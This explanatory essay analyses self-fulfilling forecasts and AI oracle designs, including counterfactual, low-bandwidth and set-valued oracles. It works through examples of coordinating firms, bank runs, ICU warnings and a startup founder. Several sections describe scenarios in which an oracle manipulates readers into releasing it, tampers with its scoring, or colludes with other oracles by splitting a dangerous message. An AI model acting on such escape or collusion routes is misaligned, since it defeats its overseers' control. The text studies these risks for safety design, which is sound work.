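If people cared only about the truth, *r* would be 0 and they would weight each signal by its precision. With a higher *r*, they give the public signal more weight than it deserves, because it also helps them guess what others will do. Everyone then makes the same mistake when the public signal is wrong. The average squared distance between people's choices and the truth is

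(*α* + (1 − *r*)²*β*) / (*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*)².

The table shows this loss for *r* = 0.75 and *β* = 1.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

A poor public signal can be worse than none. Morris and Shin proved that making the signal slightly more precise raises the group's expected loss exactly when *α*/*β* is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), where *α* is the precision of the public signal, *β* is the precision of each person's private information, and *r* is the weight people put on matching each other. Each person has good reason to follow the public signal, but when everyone does, their actions reflect much less of what they know privately. If private information takes effort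 or money to acquire, people also have less reason to acquire it. If people have no private information, a more precise public signal always helps.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is at most 1/8, at *r* = 0.75. A more precise public signal can therefore do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of an individual's private signal. Svensson considered this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysis than any private forecaster. If the public signal is at least as precise as the private ones, people are always better off with it than without it.

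Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions but questioned the original model's assumption that public and private signals have independent errors. A central bank learns from markets that have already reacted to its announcements, so what it learns may partly reflect those announcements. They gave an example in which a bank might do better to publish a less accurate estimate if its errors were independent of everyone else's. Svensson answered that in the most sensible version of that example, publishing the bank's best estimate still raises welfare. James and Lawler (2007) changed a different assumption by letting the central bank also act on its information directly through policy, and found that publishing the information is then always undesirable.

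For a public oracle, Svensson's point is reassuring as long as the oracle is more accurate than its individual readers. Correlated errors are a bigger worry if the oracle learns from prices moved by its own earlier forecasts, or if its readers' supposedly private views also come from it.

The dispute also leaves out the main benefit in the example of the 100 firms, which is that they gain by adopting the same standard. In Morris and Shin's model, guessing what others will do is a zero-sum contest, so agreement has no value for the group, and there is only one equilibrium. Svensson cites work showing that public information raises welfare in a model with increasing returns to scale, where production becomes more efficient as it grows. But even useful coordination makes people more sensitive to errors in what they all read. Angeletos and Pavan found in *Efficient Use of Information and Social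 Value of Information* (2007) that when people gain from acting alike, they react more strongly to public information, which makes the whole economy more volatile.

### Coordination at someone else's expense

The theorem of Geiger and colleagues applies to any group whose members meet its assumptions, including groups that the public would prefer not to coordinate. Suppose two ferry companies compete for 100 passengers. Each passenger costs 2 to carry, and each company can charge a fare of 6 or 10. If both charge the same fare, each carries 50 passengers. If one charges less, it carries 80 and the other carries 20. Each company's profit is as follows:

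| Company's own fare | Profit if the rival charges 6 | Profit if the rival charges 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 320 |
| 10 | 160 | 400 |

Each company does best by charging what it expects the other to charge, so a public forecast of either fare would come true. A forecast of 10 lets the companies coordinate without talking to each other and raises their combined profit from 400 to 800, with passengers paying the extra 400. If some people also stayed at home because of the higher fare, passengers would lose more than the companies gained.

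A self-fulfilling forecast can also lead people to coordinate in a way that hurts them, as in a bank run. In the newspaper example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of either a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of a run would be accurate once published. A depositor who expects a run does best to join it, even though the depositors as a group would be better off leaving their money in the bank.

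### Which conditions make the coordination valuable?

Whether a self-fulfilling forecast helps depends largely on whether people want to avoid one another or act alike. When they want to avoid one another, a higher forecast leads to a smaller crowd. The reaction function then slopes downwards, so it can equal the forecast at only one point. For the 400 diners, that point is 200. The oracle needs only information about how people react and does not have to choose among outcomes. When people want to act alike, as the 100 firms and the ferry companies do, any of several forecasts may come true if issued, and issuing one of them can be much worse than issuing none.

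In either case, the forecast is useful only if people lack an easier way to coordinate. Schelling's respondents settled on Grand Central Station without help, and two people who can telephone each other don't need a forecast to arrange lunch. Massé's case for planning was strongest for long-term investments, where many firms had to decide years ahead and could learn little from current prices. A forecast also can't help where each person's best choice is already clear but wasteful for the group, as on the country road.

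Enough people must also believe the forecast. If only 10 of the 85 undecided firms believed a forecast of 95 adopters, 20 firms would adopt the standard and together lose 40, more than the 30 that adopters would have lost without a forecast. The risk is smaller when the problem is crowding, because a forecast that few people follow changes little.

Finally, the outcome has to be good for everyone it affects, including people who never read the forecast. Judging that requires information about people's interests, which a record of correct forecasts does not contain.

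There is still little evidence that forecasts bring such benefits in practice. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen provide the clearest support, since economies given their self-consistent projections were steadier than otherwise identical ones, but each economy had only seven participants and one equilibrium. The cafeteria trial did not measure welfare, and French planning combined forecasts with subsidies and controls. None of the three shows a published forecast moving a real population from a bad equilibrium to a better one, which is the benefit a forecast could bring the 100 firms.

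## What is lost when an oracle ignores its own readers, and is the loss worth bearing?

A counterfactual oracle would never select a forecast to raise adoption among the 100 firms from 10 to 95, because it forecasts what they would do if nobody read its answer. But people usually read the answer, and the firms react to the number they see. Whether their reaction helps or hurts them depends on the baseline.

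### Three baselines for the 100 firms

So far the baseline has been 10, because none of the 85 undecided firms expected enough others to adopt the standard. Suppose some of them have heard encouraging news from business contacts and would adopt if no forecast were published. If 25 of them would, the baseline is 35, and if 40 would, it is 50. All 85 still trust a published forecast over their own impressions, so the reaction function is unchanged. Ten firms adopt after any forecast up to 40, and 95 after any higher one.

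| Baseline, which the oracle forecasts | Total payoff if nobody reads the forecast | Firms that adopt after reading it | Total payoff after reading it | Does the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | 10 | −30 | Yes |
| 35 | −17.5 | 10 | −30 | No |
| 50 | 50 | 95 | 522.5 | No |

With a baseline of 10, the forecast comes true and seems to confirm that the standard was never going to catch on. A forecast of 95 would have been just as accurate and would have left the firms 552.5 better off.

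With a baseline of 35, the firms would have done better without the oracle. The 25 hopeful firms read that only 35 will adopt, which is too few to break even, so they drop out and save 0.5 each. The ten firms with contracts can't drop out, and each now loses 3 instead of 0.5. On net, the firms together lose 12.5 more.

With a baseline of 50, the forecast is wrong by 45 firms, but it raises the total payoff from 50 to 522.5 because every undecided firm joins after reading that more than 40 will adopt.

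The oracle's answers therefore still affect what happens, but the oracle doesn't take those effects into account when choosing them. A baseline of 40 leads to a total of −30, and a baseline of 41 leads to a total of 522.5. Suppose the true baseline is 42 and the oracle estimates 39. Its squared error is 9, the same as if it had estimated 17 when the truth was 20. Estimating 39 instead of 42 would cost the firms 552.5, while estimating 17 instead of 20 would change nothing. Training penalizes both errors equally because it uses only answers that nobody read.

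### The objection that the answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig argues that questions which assume the answer will go unread rest on a false premise. Someone who asks how likely an event is "assuming I never learn this answer" knows they are about to learn it. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the oracle has given them the probability for a situation they aren't in.

In the numerical version of his startup founder example, the founder's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle answers 0.4. When she and her investors read that, their reaction lowers the chance to about 0.31, which makes the oracle's answer too high by about 0.09.

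The oracle's owners could label 0.4 as a correct answer to a different question, which would prevent a misunderstanding but would not help the firms much. Suppose the firms read that 35 of them would adopt if nobody saw the forecast. Each firm must now guess how the others will react. It should drop out if it expects them to take 35 at face value and drop out, and join if it expects them to join anyway, so the firms face the same coordination problem as before.

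Heitzig also argues that people consult an oracle to let its answer influence them, and that an oracle that ignores its readers fails to account for this. In 2025, the researchers behind the Scientist AI proposed that the system assume someone deletes its answer. They have since moved away from that assumption, and the hypothetical questions that Fornasiere and colleagues proposed in March 2026 assume that people receive an answer. Heitzig groups the two proposals together, but his objection to a false premise doesn't apply to the second in the same way.

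Fornasiere and colleagues still wanted the final choice among answers that would come true to ignore their consequences. They suggested, for example, choosing the answer that commits least about the future. This could lead to a worse outcome. In the newspaper example of Oesterheld and colleagues, any of three forecasts, a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a bank run, would come true if published. If the least committed forecast is the one closest to one half, the rule selects 60 per cent, although 10 per cent would be equally correct and much better for depositors.

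The five people who wrote the March paper also worked on the July one, in which Bengio and colleagues ask for released forecasts to be self-consistent. They argue that such forecasts best fit the Predictor's own model of the world and are therefore more accurate. They also let the Scaffold consider safety when several forecasts are self-consistent, so it could choose the 10 per cent forecast for the bank. Outside training, then, the effects of the possible answers help determine which one people receive.

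For the 100 firms, this requirement rules out publishing 35, the forecast that left them worse off than silence. It allows 10 and 95.

### Warnings that ought to fail

Staying true after people read it is a poor goal for a warning. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the biblical prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented, and the city survived. Holtman makes the same point about AI, writing that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want its predictions to become "self-negating prophecies".

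Hudson describes an intensive care unit where staff give extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70 per cent. For one type of patient, this care lowers the risk from 90 to 20 per cent. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 90 per cent for these patients, so the staff give them the extra care. The forecast is badly wrong as a prediction of what happens, but the care it prompts saves 70 of every 100 such patients.

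No forecast is self-consistent here. Bengio and colleagues say that in such cases the Scaffold can release the forecast that comes closest to matching its own result. If the forecast is 70 per cent, the patients get no extra care and 90 per cent of them die, so the gap is 20 points. A lower forecast has a wider gap, and any forecast over 70 per cent misses by more than 50 points. The closest match is therefore 70 per cent, which a score-maximising oracle would also choose and which leads to the most deaths.

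The safety check might not catch this. It blocks an answer if releasing it would make a specified harm sufficiently more likely than releasing nothing would. But without a forecast, these patients would get no extra care either, and 90 per cent of them would die. The people who write the Scaffold's criteria could set it to prioritise forecasts that save lives, but it would then have to release forecasts that are wrong by its own estimate.

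To train a counterfactual oracle, the hospital has to hide some of the forecasts. If it hides one in twenty, then 50 of every 1,000 such patients miss the extra care, and about 35 more of them die. Holtman's design avoids this because the forecasts are hidden only in the oracle's model of the world. In either design, successful warnings look like errors. Staff who see a forecast death rate of 90 per cent followed by an actual rate of 20 per cent may stop believing the forecasts, and if they then withhold the extra care, the death rate will rise towards 90 per cent.

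Predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction also works well for warnings, because overreacting to a warning often does little harm. If the staff gave these patients more care than they needed, the main loss would be the staff's time. When the prediction is about crowding, an overreaction moves the crowd to a different hour, as happened with the 400 diners in the cafeteria example.

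### Deciding whom to help

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, defend counterfactual forecasts for a related purpose. They study officials and doctors who use predictions to decide who gets a limited good, such as job training or a hospital bed. They note that when a forecast puts someone at high risk, we usually hope it will prove itself wrong, whereas we hope a low-risk forecast will make itself true.

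One objection to forecasts that allow for their own effects in order to come true is that their accuracy can harm the people they are about. Suppose gamblers bet on which hospital patients will survive, and doctors start using the bets to decide whom to admit. If the gamblers say a patient's risk of dying is low, the doctors send the patient home, and the patient may die. If they say the risk is high, the doctors treat the patient intensively, and the patient probably lives. To win their bets, the gamblers must announce a middling risk and hope that the doctors' confusion leads to middling results, even though the patients would probably do better with intensive treatment.

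But Zezulka and Genin recommend a separate forecast for each action the reader could take, rather than a forecast of a world in which nobody reads the answer. The difference matters in their main example, which draws on a 1997 study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for others, because doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care and the treatment had worked.

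Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. If nobody reads the forecast, doctors send these patients to intensive care as usual, so a counterfactual oracle predicts a 5 per cent risk of death. A hospital that admits only patients with a predicted risk over 10 per cent would then send them home, and 25 per cent would die. The oracle makes the same mistake as the statistical model, because both predict what happens under usual care.

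Zezulka and Genin write the outcome as

*Y* = *Y*¹*D* + *Y*⁰(1 − *D*),

where *D* is 1 if the doctors treat the patient and 0 if they don't, *Y*¹ is the outcome with treatment and *Y*⁰ the outcome without it. An ordinary forecast estimates *Y* and so includes a guess about *D*, which is the very thing the doctors are trying to decide. They should instead receive estimates of *Y*⁰ and *Y*¹, here 25 and 5 per cent.

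Another example, based on an Austrian employment service, shows how an ordinary forecast can become self-fulfilling. A caseworker who reads that someone is at high risk of long-term unemployment could take this to mean "unless you help" or "whatever you do". If caseworkers assume the second and give the training to someone else, the prediction comes true and nobody sees a mistake. In Swiss data, the workers at highest risk had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to gain most from it. By one estimate, giving them priority would narrow the gap between men's and women's prospects of finding work without raising long-term unemployment overall. Forecasts of each worker's outcome without training (*Y*⁰) and with it (*Y*¹) can show how much training would help, and officials who disagree about whom to favour can all use them.

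This approach assumes that publishing the two estimates doesn't change either of them. Zezulka and Genin think this is usually realistic when one person chooses the treatment and another gives it, and when the patient doesn't hear a forecast that might cause alarm. The assumption fails for the 100 firms. A firm that stays out gets 0, but a firm that adopts gets −2.9 if only the ten contracted firms join it and 5.5 if all the other undecided firms do. The oracle can't report a single payoff for adopting, because the payoff depends on what the other firms read. Forecasts for each action can help one decision-maker choose, but many decision-makers would still not know what to expect of one another.

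### How much risk would the lost benefit justify?

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept a narrower oracle, whose forecasts may be wrong once people read them, for the sake of safety. They assume the worst about an oracle that can choose its answers freely because nobody knows how powerful future AI will be, and because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

If the danger is less than certain, its probability has to be weighed against the lost benefit. The following break-even calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose the baseline for the 100 firms is 10. An oracle that chooses freely among answers brings about a harm of size *X* with probability *q*, and otherwise publishes 95, for a total of 522.5. A counterfactual oracle publishes 10, for a total of −30, and carries no risk. The free oracle has the better expected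 result if

(1 − *q*) × 522.5 − *qX* > −30,

which means

*q* < 552.5 / (522.5 + *X*).

| Size of the harm, *X* | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 5.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055% |

If the harm is 10,000, about 18 times the benefit at stake, the free oracle is worth using only when the risk is below about 5 per cent. These limits are generous for several reasons.

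- The calculation assumes that a harmless free oracle would always choose 95. If it chose 10 half the time, the limit for a harm of 10,000 would fall to 2.7 per cent. An oracle that maximises its accuracy score might always choose 10, and the extra risk would then bring no benefit at all.
- Most questions are not like this one. If only one question in 100 offers such a benefit, but the free oracle could do harm on any of them, the limit per question falls to about 0.055 per cent.
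- If the baseline were 50, the counterfactual oracle would also bring about 95 adopters, and no extra risk would be worth taking.

Assuming that the counterfactual oracle is completely safe favours it, since it too might tamper with its scoring system or respond to what other oracles publish. If it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a harm of 1,000,000, the free oracle can have up to about a 1.055 per cent chance of causing the same harm before the added risk outweighs its benefit to the firms. For very large harms, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on which oracle is safer.

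Much of the dispute is about the values of *q* and *X*. Hudson takes seriously the possibility that steering towards predictable outcomes could end in human extinction. For someone who shares that view, a better technical standard is not worth even a very small risk. Researchers who think that a predictor trained on past data only learns to predict put *q* close to zero, so they see giving up coordination as a real loss with little gained in return. Bengio and colleagues share the concern about large harms but expect their training method to keep *q* low while people continue to read the answers.

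Nobody has measured *q* for a capable system, and it may vary between questions. If *q* is the chance that training produced an oracle that steers, asking more questions adds benefits without adding new risk. With 100 questions like the one about the standard, and a single harm of 1,000,000 if the oracle is dangerous, the limit returns to 5.3 per cent. But if each question carries its own risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one harm over 1,000 questions is about 63 per cent.

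Whether the loss is worth bearing also depends on how many people follow the oracle. A forecast that nobody trusts can't coordinate 100 firms or do much damage. As more people rely on the oracle, the possible benefit and harm both grow, so a risk that was acceptable for a trade standard may be too high for a forecast that affects a whole economy.

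## Can limiting what an oracle may say keep the benefit without the steering?

Two designs fall between the counterfactual oracle and one that chooses its answers freely. They let people read every answer and take the effects into account, but leave the oracle little or no choice about what to say. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of permitted answers. Heitzig's set-valued oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

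### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the low-bandwidth oracle alongside the counterfactual one. They again assume that some possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, but here the designers keep that answer off the list of answers the oracle may give. In the strictest version, the oracle may only say yes or no. To allow more varied answers, the designers could estimate how long a message must be to do harm and permit only shorter ones.

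In one example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the owners want to know which share will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, people read the answer and may trade on it, and the owners then reward the oracle according to the company's final rank *r* among the *N* on the list:

*R* = (*N* − *r*) / (*N* − 1).

The reward is 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst. Nobody has to hide answers, so the oracle can learn from every question. *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, a post about a similar design, says that publishing the answers may make them less useful. An oracle that could have picked the best of 1,000 shares in secret might pick only one of the top ten once its owners act on its choice.

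The oracle's reward must cover only one question at a time. If later questions also counted, it could give a series of answers that are dangerous only in combination. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if the designers can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released.

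The design can also handle questions that call for judgement. In a 2019 post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask either kind of oracle. He suggested asking a low-bandwidth oracle which AI safety team to fund. The funder would also pay a second team chosen at random, and reward the oracle if the first team's work seemed better after a year. Because both teams get money, the oracle gets no advantage from the effect of funding alone. But its choice might still be self-fulfilling, for instance if good researchers wanted to join the chosen team or the judges knew which team the oracle had picked.

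### Questions whose answer decides the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a test for whether a question suits this oracle. They call a question "top answer preserving" if announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. If *o* is the oracle's answer, *o*′ is any answer on the list and ∅ is a blank answer, the condition is

argmax 𝔼(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(*R*(*o*′)).

The left-hand side is the answer that would score best if the oracle had stayed silent, and the right-hand side is the answer that scores best once people read it.

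Suppose that without an announcement, share A would rise by 20 per cent and share B by 12 per cent, and that naming a share adds 5 points to its rise. Naming B would bring it to only 17 per cent, so A is the best answer whichever share the oracle names, and the question passes. If naming a share added 10 points, naming B would bring it to 22 per cent, ahead of A. The oracle could then make either share the winner by naming it, so the question fails.

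For Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. The oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it. The question about the 100 firms is one of these. With a baseline of 10 adopters, 95 firms will adopt only if the oracle announces 95. A reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer 95 to 10.

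When a question passes the test, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle choosing from the same list. Owners who ask only such questions therefore get no more coordination than a counterfactual oracle would give them. To get more, they would have to ask the questions that Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against.

A short list also does not limit how much depends on the answer. In the newspaper example of Oesterheld and colleagues, suppose the AI may only say whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers treat "yes" as a forecast of 1 and "no" as a forecast of 0. A run then follows "yes" 94.6 per cent of the time and "no" 8.1 per cent of the time, so "yes" is right slightly more often than "no", which is right 91.9 per cent of the time. An oracle rewarded for being right therefore says "yes", and this one-bit answer is enough to ruin the bank. A short list protects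 people from elaborate manipulation, as when Armstrong's simulated oracle found the cheating answer with 101 options but not with 11, but it offers little protection when a plain answer can do the damage.

The owners could instead reward the oracle for good results, since the design lets the reward depend on anything that happens before the episode ends. If they based it on the firms' total payoff, an oracle choosing between 10 and 95 would announce 95. That would keep the benefit of coordination, but it would also give the oracle a stake in what happens, and safety would then depend entirely on the list. A commenter on *Contest* imagines that a hostile AI is about to emerge and that one of the listed courses of action would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle would recommend a different course. This worry is remote when the oracle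 is choosing between two adoption forecasts, but more serious when it advises governments.

### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig worries that an oracle could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to choose among self-consistent answers. His oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities (a credal set), such as "between 0.1 and 0.4", without indicating which numbers in the set are more likely.

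To define which set it should report, he extends the reaction function to sets. Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of the event after people read the set *C*. If *C* contains a single number *p*, this is the familiar *g*(*p*). The empty set stands for no answer, so *f*(∅) is the baseline, which Heitzig calls *a*. Now let *F*(*C*) be the set of all the probabilities that would result from announcing some part of *C*:

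*F*(*C*) = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

A set *C* is strongly self-consistent if *F*(*C*) = *C*. For the set {0.2, 0.3}, the possible announcements are the empty set, 0.2 alone, 0.3 alone, and both together. The set is strongly self-consistent if every announcement leads to a probability of 0.2 or 0.3, and both numbers occur at least once. The probability stays inside a strongly self-consistent set whether people hear all of the answer, part of it or nothing, so the set always contains the baseline.

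The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. It applies to any order-preserving operation on a complete lattice, which is an ordered collection where any group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Sets of probabilities ordered by inclusion form a complete lattice, with intersections as the lower bounds and unions as the upper ones. *F* preserves the order because a larger set has all the parts of a smaller one, so enlarging *C* can only enlarge *F*(*C*).

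To prove this, call a set *C* closed under reactions if *F*(*C*) ⊆ *C*, meaning that announcing any part of *C* never leads outside *C*. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 has this property, so at least one such set exists. Let *M* be the intersection of all such sets.

- Since *M* lies inside each of these sets, *F*(*M*) does too, so *F*(*M*) ⊆ *M*.
- Applying *F* to both sides gives *F*(*F*(*M*)) ⊆ *F*(*M*), so *F*(*M*) is itself closed under reactions. It therefore contains *M*.
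- Each set contains the other, so *F*(*M*) = *M*. Every strongly self-consistent set is closed under reactions and so contains *M*, which makes *M* the smallest.

Unlike the 1954 theorem, this proof does not require people's reactions to be continuous. It covers the drivers who take a road if the announced chance of a jam is one half or less and avoid it otherwise, for whom no single forecast is correct. Suppose they all take the road when they hear no forecast, and respond to the midpoint when they hear a range. The baseline is then 1, a certain jam. Announcing 1 empties the road, which adds 0 to the set. Announcing 0, or both numbers, causes a jam again. The smallest self-consistent set is therefore {0, 1}, which is correct but gives the drivers no information about whether there will be a jam.

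Heitzig points out that the answer can be as wide as the whole range from 0 to 1 only if no narrower set is self-consistent. He concludes that such a wide answer is information about the question, not a fault in the method. If people's reactions don't affect the event, the smallest set contains only the ordinary forecast.

### The founder's three answers

In Heitzig's example of the startup founder, single answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, and the baseline is 0.4. To extend the example to sets, Heitzig assumes that the founder responds to the midpoint *m* of the announced range, but that a wide range unsettles her and pulls the result back towards 0.4. If *w* is the width of the range,

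*f*(*C*) = (1 − 0.6*w*) *g*(*m*) + 0.6*w* × 0.4.

The oracle's answer is a set of probabilities that starts empty. In each round, the oracle adds the probabilities that would result from announcing each subset of the current set. With no announcement, the chance is 0.40, so it adds 0.40. Announcing 0.40 would lower the chance to 0.31, so it adds 0.31. Announcing 0.31 alone would lead to 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together would lead to 0.27, so it adds both in the next round.

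The process approaches a set that contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. The set includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The baseline is below 0.8, the unstable answer that separates the two regions, so a process that starts from the baseline drifts down to 0.1 and never reaches 0.9, although that answer would also come true.

Heitzig's "even-handed" variant avoids this dependence on the baseline by reporting the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single answer. In the example, that set is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

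His formula also gives the founder's chance of success after each answer.

| Answer that the founder reads | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| 0.40, the baseline | 0.31 |
| The smallest self-consistent set, from 0.10 to 0.40 with gaps | 0.22 |
| The even-handed set, from 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each set is accurate, because the chance that results from reading it lies inside it. But the smallest set nearly halves the founder's chance compared with silence, and harms her more than the baseline forecast would, even though the oracle did not choose this result. The even-handed set leaves her chance almost exactly what it would have been without an oracle. Heitzig made up the formula for illustration, so the sizes of these effects are not evidence about real founders.

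### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A set with gaps is awkward to report and to compute. If the oracle may only report intervals, Heitzig proves that the answer takes a simple form under three conditions:

- The reaction function *g* is continuous.
- It never falls as the forecast rises.
- Announcing a range never leads to a result outside the results of announcing the single numbers in it. Heitzig calls this "no overshoot".

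The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline *a* to *p*\*, the limit of the sequence *a*, *g*(*a*), *g*(*g*(*a*)), and so on. If someone repeatedly asked an ordinary oracle the question, each time telling it how people would react to its previous answer, the answers would settle at *p*\*.

The sequence converges because *g* never decreases as its input increases. If the first step goes down, every later step goes down or stays put, and since the sequence cannot go below 0, it must approach a limit. Because *g* is continuous, that limit is self-consistent. Every self-consistent interval contains the baseline, and therefore also *g*(*a*) and each later number in the sequence, so none can be smaller than the interval this sequence produces.

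The startup example breaks the no-overshoot condition because an answer of "0.99 to 1" would lead to about 0.946, which is lower than the result of answering 0.99 alone (0.948) or 1 alone (0.95). Even so, the smallest interval in this example is the one the theorem would suggest, from 0.10 to 0.40.

Heitzig shows that running the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable answer can fail. If the founder's baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable answer would be 0.9, but announcing 0.6 would lower her chance to 0.54, and repeated announcements would take it down to 0.1. An interval from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore leave out the result of announcing 0.6, one of its own endpoints. The correct interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

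The 100 firms illustrate the effect on coordination, but the theorem doesn't cover them, because their reaction function jumps from 10 to 95 at a forecast of 40 and so isn't continuous. With a baseline of 35, announcing 35 leads 10 firms to adopt, and so does announcing 10. The interval therefore runs from 10 to 35, which excludes the outcome in which 95 firms adopt. Every number in it is too low for an undecided firm to break even, so an undecided firm that believes the answer stays out.

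| Baseline | Interval reported | Firms that adopt after reading it | Total payoff | Total payoff if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 only | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| 35 | 10 to 35 | 10 | −30 | −17.5 |
| 50 | 50 to 95 | 95 | 522.5 | 50 |

The firms end up with the same totals as with a counterfactual oracle, but the counterfactual forecasts of 35 and 50 turn out to be wrong, while the intervals contain the actual outcomes. Heitzig's rule therefore corrects the false answers he objects to without helping the firms reach a better equilibrium. He argues that the other equilibria can be left out because someone who starts at the baseline won't reach them. But reaching one of them is the only benefit a forecast could provide to the firms.

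### Does a wide answer coordinate anyone?

Under the even-handed rule, the oracle would tell the firms that between 10 and 95 of them will adopt. They may learn from this that the better outcome is possible, but each undecided firm must still guess how the others will respond. If the others all stay out, a firm that joins loses 2.9, and if they all join, it gains 5.5. It should join if it thinks the chance of the others joining is above 2.9/8.4, or about 35 per cent. A credal set deliberately leaves out such chances. If every firm prepares for the worst, only the ten firms with contracts adopt, and if every firm assumes even odds, all 95 do. The oracle's answer is correct in both cases, so a firm can't tell from it which outcome to expect.

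In the laboratory experiment in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, showing a band of uncertainty around the central bank's projection weakened coordination but kept much of the benefit. Participants forecast inflation in groups of seven, and their forecasts affected the inflation they were trying to predict. Among groups new to the task, about 14 per cent of participants made rational forecasts for the next period when the bank published no projection. The share was 86 per cent when the bank published a single number and 57 per cent when it added the band to that number.

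A credal set may do worse, because it has no central number for people to settle on. But the participants had only one equilibrium to find, and no experiment appears to have tested a set that covers two. An interval such as 50 to 95 might coordinate the firms well, since the best action is the same for every number in it.

Information designed for the purpose can bring even very cautious people to act together. Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, study people deciding whether to get vaccinated or adopt a technology, where each person gains more if others do the same. They assume that when there are several equilibria, people settle on the one with the fewest participants. The mathematics resembles Heitzig's, because one finds this equilibrium by starting with nobody taking part and repeatedly working out who would then want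 to join.

A designer who knows more than the participants about the benefits can still get everyone to join by inviting them in stages. Each invitee assumes that only those invited earlier will accept. If the order is random and nobody knows their place in it, an undecided firm expects 42 of the other 84 to have been invited before it. Adding the ten contracted firms and itself makes 53 adopters, for a gain of 1.3, so accepting an invitation can be worthwhile even on this cautious assumption.

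The method also needs some chance that joining pays whatever others do, to give the first people invited a reason to accept. In the example of the 100 firms, everyone knows joining alone loses money, so the designer would need to add something like a possible subsidy. Farhadi and Chli find that, under their assumptions, the best policy gets either everyone or nobody to join, depending on the circumstances. Their tests were computer calculations with no human participants. The method also relies on a designer who wants a particular outcome and picks messages to produce it, the kind of discretion Heitzig's rule takes away from the oracle.

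### What the rule leaves open

Heitzig notes that little is known about the general shape of the smallest set, or about when it coincides with the even-handed one. He also leaves open which of the two rules should be the standard. In the startup example, the founder's chance is 0.22 under one rule and 0.41 under the other, so whoever writes the rule, rather than the oracle, influences the outcome. Heitzig suggests that his rule could serve the Scaffold in the Scientist AI design, though the Scaffold releases a single answer and his oracle reports a set.

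Finding the answer can also take a lot of computation. Each round tries every part of the current set, and the number of parts doubles with each number added, so the fifth round could produce 65,536 numbers. The interval theorem avoids this when its conditions hold. For other cases, Heitzig restricts the oracle to a finite collection of possible answers, which guarantees that the process stops. For a single probability, this can mean just rounding the ends of the interval outwards to two decimal places. He extends the method to forecasts of several quantities at once. With *d* quantities, each between 0 and 1, and a precision setting *k*, the rounded answer is self-consistent to within 3*d*/*k*. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 for three quantities therefore requires *k* = 180.

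The hardest of his open problems is how the oracle would learn *f*, since the rule depends on what would follow every part of an answer, but people see only what follows the whole answer. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be for a different kind of set-valued forecast. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to build sets that contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. Mahrous and Di Pietro ask whether such sets still contain the truth that often after a predictor has changed the world it predicts and developers have retrained it until it settles.

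Whether a method can guarantee sets that are both reliable and informative depends on a number *L*, which measures how strongly the world responds to a change in the predictor. For a single published probability, *L* is the steepest slope of the reaction function. If *L* is below 1, the guarantee is possible but takes about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at *L* = 0.5 and 100 times as much at *L* = 0.9. If *L* is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can provide the guarantee in every such world.

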